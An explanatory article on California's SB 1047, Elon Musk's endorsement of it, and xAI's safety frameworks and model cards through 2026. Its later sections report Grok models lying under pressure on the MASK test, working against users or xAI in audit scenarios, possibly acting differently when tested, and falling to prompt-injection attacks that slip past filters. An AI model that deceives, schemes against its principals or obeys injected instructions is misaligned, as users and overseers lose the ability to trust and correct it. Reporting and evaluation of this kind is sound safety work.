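# Elon Musk's support for SB 1047 and how AI safety advocates have treated xAI

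## What were SB 1047 and xAI?

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test whether those models could help cause mass casualties or damage on a similar scale, and to guard against such harm. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. xAI is an AI company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. Its main product is the chatbot Grok. Most large AI developers opposed SB 1047, but Musk publicly supported it in the last days before the legislature's final votes.

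### What the bill would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The bill would also have applied to developers who fine-tuned (further trained) such a model, if the extra training used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would have risen only with inflation. A start-up spending $20 million on its own model would therefore not have been covered.

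SB 1047 defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The definition also covered harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime, as well as other harms of similar severity. It excluded harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

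SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training began, to protect the model against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control, so it did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves. The protocol had to describe the tests for critical harm and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The public would have seen a redacted version, and the attorney general could have requested the full text.

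The heaviest duty came before release, when a developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records that would let someone else repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training and evaluation. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and a senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement to the attorney general. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model.

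Under the bill, a developer also could not stop employees from going to the attorney general or the state's labor commissioner, or punish them for it, if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground applied even if the employer had broken no law.

The attorney general would have enforced SB 1047 and could have sued for up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, that comes to $10 million and $30 million. Brice (2024) wrote in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that late amendments spared a company from punishment unless its model harmed the public. But these penalties also applied to an imminent threat to public safety, and the attorney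 general could also ask a court to order a developer to stop. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare its safety protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models, which could have counted against a developer well behind its peers on safety.

### Supporters, opponents and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote the bill. In California, outside organisations can officially sponsor a bill, and SB 1047 had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, sponsored it through its Action Fund, which KQED described as its lobbying arm. The other two were Encode Justice, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI rules, and Economic Security Project Action's California branch, whose director, Teri Olle, presented the bill as a way to hold large technology companies to account. *Senator Wiener’s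 Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a release from Wiener's office, listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, as supporters.

Wiener called the bill "light-touch" and, according to CalMatters (2024), said its purpose was to put into law the safety testing that companies had already promised President Biden and foreign leaders. Three of those companies, OpenAI, Google and Meta, wrote to lawmakers with their concerns about the bill, as TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* recounts, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned loudly against it. *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’* (Ghaffary, 2024) also names as opponents the start-up incubator Y Combinator and several prominent Democrats, including the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, Representative Ro Khanna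 and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed.

OpenAI argued that the federal government should set AI rules, and that a patchwork of state laws would drive businesses out of California. Wiener replied that Congress had shown little sign of acting. The bill would also have applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it had its offices, so moving away would not by itself have avoided it. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist and former Google executive, objected on the more basic ground that lawmakers should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the technology itself. He also expected the bill to discourage developers from releasing open models, which anyone can download and alter, and so to deprive researchers of the means to study them.

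Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI with a reputation for caution, took a middle position. After Wiener adopted several of its proposed amendments, the company said that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh the costs". Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) counted both Anthropic and Musk as cautious supporters. Brice, however, reports that Anthropic's letter to Newsom declined to support or oppose the final version outright. That left Musk as the only head of a large AI developer who had plainly asked for the bill to pass.

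Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and the Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The industry's campaign grew over the summer, and the later votes were closer. On 28 August the Assembly approved an amended version by 48 votes to 16, according to the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). Ghaffary reported the count that evening as 41–9, and Wiener's office gave it as 49–15. The Senate accepted the amendments the next day by 30 votes to 9, and the bill reached the governor on 9 September.

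In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected to the bill's design, which used cost and computing power to determine which models were dangerous. Newsom argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". It would also impose strict requirements on large models even when people used them for the most basic tasks. Newsom agreed with Wiener on the need to act early, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". Wiener replied that the veto left developers of extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

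### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on the most advanced AI models. Its three leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group reported in June 2025, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on its recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect at the start of 2026. Although Newsom had objected to computing thresholds, SB 53 uses the same one as SB 1047, 10²⁶ operations, to decide which models it covers. Its main duties apply to developers who pass that threshold and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

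*California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2025) explains that these large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, report on their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. All developers above the computing threshold must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. SB 53 also protects employees who report risks, though it covers a narrower group than SB 1047 would have. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a tenth of what SB 1047 would have allowed for a first offence involving a newly trained model at the bill's lowest threshold.

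SB 53 left out most of what SB 1047 would have forced developers to do. It has no ban on releasing a dangerous model and no shutdown requirement, and lawmakers dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030. It also sets no safety standard. According to an analysis by lawmakers' staff, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. A company can therefore comply while doing little about those risks, as long as it promises little and does not mislead anyone about what it does.

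The industry calls the plan SB 53 requires a safety framework. It is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model passes a set limit. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, before any law required one. The tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, measure whether a model can help with severe harm. For instance, testers might check whether untrained people get further with a step in making a biological weapon when they have the model's help than when they have only a search engine. If the result crosses the framework's limit, the developer is supposed to respond, for example with stronger filters on what the model will answer or tighter security around the model itself.

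Developers report the tests and their results in a system card, also called a model card, which they publish with the model. SB 53 lets developers meet their reporting duty with such a card. According to the committee's analysis, these cards vary widely in depth, and the differences can make some models look safer than they are. Even a long system card tells readers very little about catastrophic risk if it leaves out dangerous-capability evaluations.

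### xAI

Musk registered xAI in Nevada in March 2023 and announced it that July, with the stated aim of understanding "the true nature of the universe". xAI released its chatbot, Grok, in November, at first to paying users of X, formerly Twitter, which Musk had bought in 2022. xAI acquired X in March 2025. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, and the AI business is now also called SpaceXAI. Some press reports date the SpaceX merger to 2025, perhaps through confusion with the earlier deal.

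SpaceX went public on 12 June 2026. Investors who want a stake in xAI now buy SpaceX stock, and SpaceX must tell them about the material risks of its AI business as well as its rocket business. SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold counts affiliates' revenue, so after the merger a developer inside SpaceX easily exceeds it, whatever Grok itself earns.

### Musk's record on AI risk before August 2024

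Musk's support for SB 1047, a state AI safety bill, in 2024 was consistent with warnings he had made since 2014. In August of that year he wrote on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". That October, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he compared building it to "summoning the demon" and suggested regulatory oversight at the national and perhaps international level. In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, which distributed it as grants for safety research. In July 2017 he told a meeting of US state governors that AI should be regulated before it did damage.

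Musk also co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, with Sam Altman and others, as a non-profit that would develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. He left its board in 2018, which OpenAI attributed at the time to a possible conflict with Tesla's own AI work. In 2024, after Musk had sued, OpenAI published emails to support its account that he had wanted to control the company or merge it with Tesla. His history with OpenAI is better explained by both a sincere fear of AI and a desire to be the one who builds it than by either motive alone.

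In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called on all AI developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. He had registered xAI about two weeks before the letter appeared, and he announced the company less than four months after it. Critics concluded that he wanted his competitors to stop while he caught up. Musk later said that he had known the letter would be futile and had signed to put his view on record. Both accounts fit the dates, and his signature doesn't show which is true, since nobody paused and he gave up nothing by signing.

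By August 2024 xAI was a serious competitor, having raised $6 billion in May. Musk had dropped his lawsuit against OpenAI in June and filed a new one at the start of August. SB 1047 would have applied to both xAI and OpenAI once they trained a model above its thresholds.

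## What did Musk's endorsement do for SB 1047?

Musk's endorsement brought SB 1047 a burst of press attention and gave the bill's supporters an answer to the charge that they were hostile to technology. There is no evidence that it changed any votes, and it did not prevent the veto. The endorsement was one post on X on 26 August 2024, two days before the Assembly voted and five days before that year's deadline for passing bills.

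### The post

"This is a tough call and will make some people upset," Musk wrote, before concluding that California "should probably pass" the bill. In the full statement, which Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill* reproduces, he compared AI with any other product or technology that governments regulate because it could endanger the public. The comparison made the bill sound routine. Cars and rockets, the products of Musk's two largest companies, already have federal safety regulators. Musk also said he had argued for regulating AI for over 20 years, although his best-known warnings date only from 2014. He did not discuss any of the bill's provisions, ask for changes or say what he expected it to cost xAI.

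There is little evidence that xAI itself took a position. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and supported the bill, lists "X.AI" among the developers in favour but cites no company statement. News reports attributed the support to Musk personally, and the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) identified him as the chief executive of Tesla. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, which supporters published after the veto, names several AI start-ups among the bill's backers but mentions Musk only as an individual who had praised the bill.

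None of these accounts mentions a letter, testimony or a lobbyist from xAI. OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had registered lobbyists working on SB 1047, according to Ghaffary. State lobbying filings might show that xAI had one too, but unless they do, it is more accurate to say that Musk supported the bill than that xAI did.

### How each side received it

Wiener welcomed Musk's support, though he said in KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* that neither of them was a fan of the other. He said they had "common ground" on this subject and called Musk's position "very consistent with his long history". His office's press release on the Assembly vote and its next one, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, both quote Hinton at length and include statements from all three co-sponsors, but don't mention Musk.

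Party politics is the most likely reason. Musk had endorsed Donald Trump for president in July. Three days later, he said he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas in protest at a California law on gender identity in schools that Newsom had just signed. SB 1047 still needed votes from a mostly Democratic legislature and Newsom's signature.

The fullest account of the reaction at Andreessen Horowitz is *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* by Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), who backed the bill and thought the firm's campaign against it was dishonest. He writes that people there assumed Musk was simply trying to hurt his enemies. He also describes critics who asked why Musk was building AI at all if he believed it might destroy humanity, and he concedes that this was "a pretty great point".

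Reporters treated the post as significant, partly because it came so late. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, called Musk a "powerful voice at a critical juncture". A San Francisco Chronicle story, republished as Government Technology's *California AI Bill Attracts Famous Critics, Supporters*, reported the post alongside a letter opposing the bill that Mayor Breed had sent the same day. Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) was more sceptical, noting the pause letter and that Musk's own AI work had gone ahead, "often with fewer safeguards than rivals".

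Of the bill's supporters, Alexander gave the endorsement the most weight, writing that it had excited him more than any other. Opponents in Silicon Valley had presented SB 1047 as the work of "nanny-state Democrats" who wanted to crush progress. Endorsements from Hinton or an actors' union could do little against that charge, because people who believed it already distrusted academics and unions. Musk built rockets and electric cars and was openly hostile to Democratic regulators, so nobody could plausibly call him an enemy of progress. His support suggested that someone could love technology, dislike government and still want this bill.

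The argument is sound, but it applies to an audience that had little say over the bill. Many of the most prominent politicians against SB 1047 were Democrats, and Musk's dislike of their party did not make his endorsement more persuasive to them. The public needed little persuading. Alexander cites a poll, with wording both sides had agreed on, in which Californians favoured the bill by 62 percent to 25. That leaves the investors and founders who admired Musk, and none is known to have dropped their opposition because of his post.

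### Where the other developers stood

OpenAI had publicly opposed the bill five days before Musk's post. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that chemical, biological and nuclear threats were national security matters that federal agencies had the expertise to handle. It said that if states competed for the few available specialists, both levels of government would be weaker. The company instead supported several bills in Congress, including one to establish the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, in law. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise "a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024).

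Mowshowitz accused OpenAI of inconsistency because it was backing another California bill at the time, AB 3211, which would have required labels on AI-made images, video and audio. The accusation is only partly fair, because OpenAI had explicitly left deepfakes to the states in its letter and wanted only the rules for the most powerful models to come from Washington. But no such federal rules were in sight, so OpenAI was asking California to wait to regulate those models.

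Google and Meta objected on economic grounds. Google predicted that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024), and Meta wrote that the bill would deter innovation in the state. Meta had another reason to worry because its Llama models were open, and it held events to campaign against the bill. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that the companies "just don't want to face that accountability" for harm their models might do.

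Anthropic had more influence on SB 1047 than Musk did, because it got involved while Wiener was still changing the text. In July it said it could not support the bill without amendments. Wiener then removed the criminal penalties for perjury, dropped a proposed new state agency for advanced AI, and lowered the legal standard from "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe to "reasonable care". By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic got three of its major requests in full and most of two others, and Wiener refused one. Musk posted his endorsement after these changes and did not request any others in the post.

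These positions badly weakened one of the main arguments against the bill. Opponents often claimed that SB 1047 was an attempt at regulatory capture, in which large companies wanted rules that they could afford and smaller competitors could not. If that were true, the largest developers should have supported the bill, but three of them opposed it. Alexander thought this proved the claim "exactly wrong", though he did not think it had changed any opponent's mind.

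"Exactly wrong" is a little too strong, because a rule can help some large companies at the expense of others. The two that leaned towards SB 1047, Anthropic and Musk's xAI, were both trying to catch up with OpenAI, and some opponents switched to calling the bill an Anthropic plot. Musk's support made the charge of regulatory capture slightly harder to rebut than if every large developer had opposed the bill. But SB 1047 gave neither challenger any exemption that OpenAI lacked, and its cost thresholds left out the small companies it was supposedly meant to crush.

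### Why Musk might have done it

Mowshowitz thought the post was sincere because Musk admitted to mixed feelings, expected to anger people and posted anyway, which was unlike his usual political statements. This argument treats the post as a costly signal, an act that is informative because someone insincere would be unlikely to accept its consequences. But the post seems to have done Musk little harm. He was going against Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in xAI that May, but the firm invested again in December.

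Anthropic risked more than xAI did, though its letter on the bill was more guarded than Musk's endorsement. One prominent opponent called for a boycott of the company. Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, warned that Anthropic's API customers, the businesses that pay to build products on its models, would notice its position. xAI was not yet selling that kind of access, so it had little such business to lose.

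Musk's support for SB 1047 matched his earlier warnings about AI, as it would if he was sincere. But sincere concern might also have led him to do more than write one post, especially in September, when Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill. There is no public evidence that Musk lobbied Newsom.

Rivalry with OpenAI could explain the timing. Musk had filed his second lawsuit against the company three weeks earlier, and OpenAI's letter opposing the bill was still in the news. But SB 1047 was a poor way to hold OpenAI back. Both companies would have had the same duties, and xAI would have had more new work to do because, unlike OpenAI, it had not yet published a safety framework. Any advantage for Musk lay in embarrassing OpenAI, which had called for regulation for years and then opposed this bill.

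A more cynical explanation, that Musk backed SB 1047 because it would have cost xAI little, is not enough on its own. xAI could certainly have paid for safety tests and an annual audit after its latest funding round, but Google, Meta and OpenAI could have afforded compliance at least as easily, and they fought the bill. The bill would still have applied to xAI. As Hetzner noted, it would probably have affected Musk himself, and xAI had just opened a large new computing centre in Memphis to train its models.

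None of this explains why Musk, who disliked most Californian regulation, chose to support this bill. Dan Hendrycks may be the reason. He directed the Center for AI Safety, whose Action Fund sponsored SB 1047, and he also advised xAI, as Fortune (2024) had reported six weeks before the post. Alexander guesses that Hendrycks deserves much of the credit, but does not describe any conversation between the two men. The most plausible account is that Musk was sincerely worried about AI, had one of the bill's main advocates as an adviser to his company, and risked little by speaking up, so he would not have needed a very strong conviction to endorse it.

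### The votes and the veto

SB 1047 passed the Assembly with 48 votes, seven more than the 41 needed for a majority of its 80 seats. The American Prospect described an early count of 41 to 9 as only an initial tally. For Musk's post to have decided the outcome, at least eight of those 48 members must have voted yes because of it. In the Senate, where a bill needs 21 votes, 30 senators approved the final version, so he would have had to win over at least ten. The Senate had already passed the bill almost unanimously in May, three months before he said anything about it.

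Republicans were the legislators most likely to listen to Musk. The American Prospect counted at least two Republicans among the first 41 votes for the bill, which would still have passed 46 to 16 without them. News reports quote only one lawmaker on the endorsement, Wiener, who wrote the bill. No report identifies a member who changed sides because of Musk. Even a favourable mention in the floor debate would be weak evidence of his influence, since politicians often cite a famous supporter for a decision they have already made.

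The post may have had less visible effects, such as reassuring a few members who already leaned towards yes or making it easier for people in the industry to speak up. Nobody seems to have measured this, and opinion polls on the bill did not test whether Musk's support made any difference. Mowshowitz hoped the post would help keep AI safety from becoming a partisan issue, which is also hard to test with a single bill.

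Musk's endorsement did not stop Newsom from vetoing the bill. The veto message does not mention Musk, and its main objection was to the bill's thresholds, which Musk's post had not addressed. While the bill awaited his decision, Newsom told a Salesforce conference that he wanted to "maintain our dominance" in AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), though he also spoke of a responsibility to address the more extreme risks.

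Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, suggested to KQED that Newsom may have found a veto safer because so many people in the industry were calling the bill dangerous. If so, the bill needed support from a major AI developer, but one hesitant post could not outweigh opposition from OpenAI, Google, Meta and much of the venture capital business. Alexander, who drew on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, gave more weight to personal ties. He pointed to Ron Conway, an investor who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive the 2021 recall election and reportedly lobbied against SB 1047. Alexander could not show that this decided the matter. But if personal ties did matter, Musk was in a poor position to help, because he had quarreled publicly with Newsom that summer.

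## Does xAI manage the risks Musk warns about?

xAI manages some of them, less carefully and less openly than its main rivals. It tests its models for knowledge that could help with weapons, and it filters requests about biological and chemical ones. But in 2025 it set very loose limits and released two models that exceeded one of them, and its framework of June 2026 has no numerical limits at all. Its work on losing control of an AI system, the danger behind many of Musk's warnings, is thinner still.

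### The Seoul commitment and the first draft

In May 2024, three months before Musk endorsed SB 1047, xAI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. The signatories promised to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below them. They also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, adds that they agreed to disclose what their models could do and to be open about their risk assessments. The commitments were voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds.

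xAI met the Paris deadline with its *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), dated 10 February. The draft covered malicious use and loss of control, and concentrated on misuse that could kill more than a hundred people or do over $1 billion of damage. xAI listed public tests for each risk, but instead of a limit it gave a placeholder, "X%", and an example. For a test of practical virology the example was 15 percent. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on that test, and the best language models of the time scored 35.4 percent.

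xAI wrote that its safeguards would be adequate only if Grok's scores were within the limits, then added that the expected benefits of a release might outweigh a bad result on a particular test. None of this had any effect yet, because xAI had not chosen the limits and the draft applied only to "future models not currently in development". That left out Grok 3, which came out a week later. It arguably left out Grok 4 too, since xAI later gave September 2024 as the start of that model's training.

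xAI promised an updated version within three months, which meant by 10 May 2025, and missed the date. Another copy, xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), is dated 20 February, which would move the deadline to 20 May. The final framework came out on 20 August, three months late even by the more generous count.

### Grok 4 without a system card

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, after the missed deadline and before the final framework, and published no system card with it. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, called xAI's approach "completely irresponsible", according to Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified*. Barak complained that xAI had released nothing about dangerous-capability evaluations and that Grok offered advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless". Marks conceded that OpenAI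 and Google had problems of their own with safety reporting, but said they at least tested their models before release and wrote down what they found. Steven Adler, who had earlier led dangerous-capability evaluations at OpenAI, argued that governments and the public deserved to know how companies were handling such risks.

Barak and Marks worked for xAI's competitors, which Barak acknowledged in his post. But their main complaint was correct and easy to check. xAI did not answer when Fortune asked whether a system card existed.

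Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, replied that it was "false" to say the company had done no dangerous-capability evaluations. Some outlets misreported this as confirmation that it had done none. He gave no results, so outsiders could not tell which tests xAI had run or answer Marks's question about whether the results called for more safeguards.

xAI published results six weeks after the release, in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). The card is consistent with what Hendrycks said, since it reports tests in biology, chemistry and hacking. But xAI gave no dates for the tests and described the versions of Grok 4 it was offering in August, so the card cannot show what the company knew in July. On the virology test, Grok 4 got 60 percent of the text-only questions right through the API and 71 percent in the web version, far above the experts' 22.1 percent. xAI named biology as its "area of highest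 concern" and reported that it had put filters on requests related to biological and chemical weapons.

If xAI already had similar results in July, Hendrycks's reply makes the release look worse, because the company would have known that its model outscored experts at troubleshooting work with viruses. AI Lab Watch, a watchdog run by Zach Stein-Perlman, wrote in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that Grok 4 had no meaningful guardrails at its release. Even after the card came out, the model answered the group's request for detailed procedures for making sarin, a nerve agent, though it had stopped doing so by the time the critique appeared.

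The sarin test is hard to reconcile with xAI's claim that Grok 4 answered at most 1 percent of harmful requests. AI Lab Watch suspected that xAI's test questions were unrealistic, perhaps because they stated the harmful intention outright. In November, xAI also admitted in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) that results it had mistakenly presented as covering six languages came from English prompts alone. With all six languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 5 to 7 percent of harmful requests.

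xAI also edited the Grok 4 card without saying so. The first version named the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, as an outside tester of the model's hacking ability. Within two days xAI had removed the name, but it kept the claim that "third-party testing" had found Grok 4 weaker than a human professional, and it left the date on the card unchanged. AI Lab Watch found this "somewhat suspicious" and did not know the reason.

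### The August 2025 framework and Grok Code Fast 1

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published on the same day as the Grok 4 card, covered the same two kinds of risk as the draft and set two limits. A model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests from a restricted set on biology and chemistry, which xAI had compiled with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It should also be dishonest on fewer than half the questions in a test called MASK, which was the limit for loss of control.

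The draft's example limits on dangerous knowledge and skills had disappeared. Grok 4 would have exceeded every one of those for which its card gave a score:

| Test | Example limit in the February draft | Grok 4 (API) |
|---|---|---|
| Practical virology (VCT) | 15% | 60% |
| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP-Bio) | 65% | 87% |
| Finding errors in lab protocols (BioLP-bench) | 20% | 47% |
| Hacking challenges (Cybench) | 30% | 43% |
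| Hazardous hacking knowledge (WMDP-Cyber) | 50% | 79% |

xAI had a reasonable argument for the change. It ran these tests with the safeguards off, and a model that knows a lot of virology may still be safe to offer if its filters work. Its rivals were moving the same way. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all stopped claiming that their best models lacked dangerous biology capabilities, and now relied on blocking misuse. But then everything depends on how well the filters stand up to people who try to get round them. xAI did not say whether its 1-in-20 limit applied to such attempts, and it published no figures for the filter until November.

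The framework set no limits for other risks. xAI relied on training its models to refuse to help with cyberattacks, and it did not test them for radiological or nuclear weapons risks because it considered the relevant information and materials well guarded.

xAI called its two limits "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment". On a natural reading, a model that fails them should not go out. The framework named no one to enforce this and described no procedure for fixing and retesting a model, and it kept the clause about expected benefits. xAI also weakened its plan for emergencies. In February it had written that it "would immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat and would shut a system down if running it made a catastrophe much more likely. In August it only "may" do either.

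MASK tests a model by asking about the same fact twice. In one example, testers tell the model that it is a marketing assistant for a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. In a separate conversation, testers ask the same question neutrally. An answer given under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts a belief the model holds consistently without pressure. Evasions and refusals do not count as lies, so a model can have a low rate of lying without being honest very often. Grok 2, an older model, lied on 63 percent of the questions and was honest on 14 percent.

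Six days after the framework, xAI published its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), for a model that writes software. The model's dishonesty rate on MASK was 71.9 percent. xAI released it even though the framework's limit was below 50 percent.

In the card, xAI noted that the rate was higher than Grok 4's 43 percent but did not mention the limit. It suggested that safety training might be partly responsible, because it taught the model to answer anything that was not clearly a request for help with a prohibited activity. xAI said the MASK result did "not currently pose serious concerns" because the model had less knowledge that could be misused than Grok 4 did, and few people were likely to use a coding tool as a general assistant.

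The framework had no exception for coding models. xAI could have tried to rely on the clause about benefits, but it did not argue that the benefits outweighed the risk. AI Lab Watch, which found the breach, asked what theory of loss of control would exclude coding agents. A coding agent edits files and runs commands, so it can do damage in more ways than a chatbot that only writes replies. The Information reported the finding in the week Newsom signed SB 53, and quoted Stein-Perlman's complaint that xAI was breaking its policy and "trying to do so quietly".

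The same thing happened within a month with Grok 4 Fast, which xAI offered in two modes. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the model lied on 47 percent of the questions when it reasoned before answering and on 63 percent when it answered directly. xAI had found that a short instruction to be truthful cut the rates to 21 and 54 percent, but it left that line out of the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. Developers who needed a truthful model could add it themselves. A month earlier, xAI had stated in the framework that it used the system prompt to tell its models not to deceive users. Grok 4.1 then passed in November, with rates of 49 percent in one mode and 46 percent in the other.

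These scores are weak evidence of whether any of the models was dangerous. As AI Lab Watch points out, MASK measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to, and a model with hidden goals would have reason to appear honest in a test. xAI wrote in its framework that a model might behave differently if it recognised it was being tested. The breach is better evidence about the company, which chose an easy limit and ignored it within a week. A week after posting its critique, AI Lab Watch wrote that xAI had not replied.

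The framework's claim about security was doubtful too. xAI wrote, without offering evidence, that its protections could stop a motivated thief who lacked government backing from stealing its critical model information. The same day, news broke that xAI had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of conversations between users and Grok. A week later, Musk said an engineer had taken the company's entire code repository.

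### The frameworks under SB 53

xAI revised its policy on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, and renamed it. In the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) it declared that it complied with the law and took over the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The definition covers expert-level help with weapons, serious crimes that an AI system commits without meaningful human supervision, and a model that escapes its developer's control. xAI also added periodic audits by the staff responsible for each risk, and a review of catastrophic risks before it used a new model widely inside the company.

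xAI kept the two numerical limits, the clause about benefits and the emergency steps that it "may" take. But SB 53 now gave them legal force. California's attorney general could easily have proved another case like Grok Code Fast 1, because both the limit and the score would have been in xAI's own documents. xAI's best defence would probably have been the clause about benefits.

Six months later the limits were gone. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force from 30 June, follows the terminology of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers and covers four areas:

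- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation, meaning large-scale harm through a model's ability to influence people

Some of xAI's promises are firmer than before. It now promises to do a full risk assessment at least once a year and to release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it no longer reserves the right to let benefits outweigh a failed test. It is also more open about hacking. In 2025 it stressed that its models were weaker than human professionals, but it now writes that frontier models can already give attackers meaningful help.

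But the framework does not define "acceptable". xAI refers to thresholds and "risk tiers" without giving any, so outsiders can't compare a model's score with a limit, the way AI Lab Watch did in 2025. xAI may have unpublished numbers, but SB 53 does not require it to publish them.

### The system cards of 2026

On loss of control, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card*, dated 7 April 2026, was a clear improvement. xAI gave outside testers an early version of the model and asked them to look for deception and scheming, though it did not name them or publish their findings. It also ran an automated audit, in which software tests a model in invented situations designed to bring out bad behaviour. Grok 4.20 worked against its user in 14 percent of the relevant scenarios, compared with 23 percent for Grok 4, and against xAI in 4 percent, compared with 12 percent. Some of these scenarios involved extreme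 wrongdoing, such as an operator deliberately flooding a village, so working against the user or xAI did not always indicate malice.

The dishonesty rate fell to 27 percent on a modified version of MASK. xAI compared this with 43 percent for Grok 4, the same figure it reported in August 2025, before it modified the test. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the change to the test.

Grok 4.20 was worse than Grok 4 at resisting abuse. When testers hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working, the attacks succeeded 33 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4.20 also complied with 30 percent of explicitly harmful agent tasks, up from 14 percent. xAI concluded that the model did not pose significantly more risk than earlier models.

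The card had careless mistakes. xAI wrote in the text that Grok 4.20 did worse than humans on a test about cloning DNA, but the table shows the model scoring 67 percent and humans 60. The sentence came from the Grok 4.1 card, where it had been true. xAI also gave no score for the restricted biology and chemistry requests, although its 1-in-20 limit was still in force. In November its filter had missed 3 percent of direct biology requests, which was within the limit, and 20 percent of those that used prompt injection to get past it.

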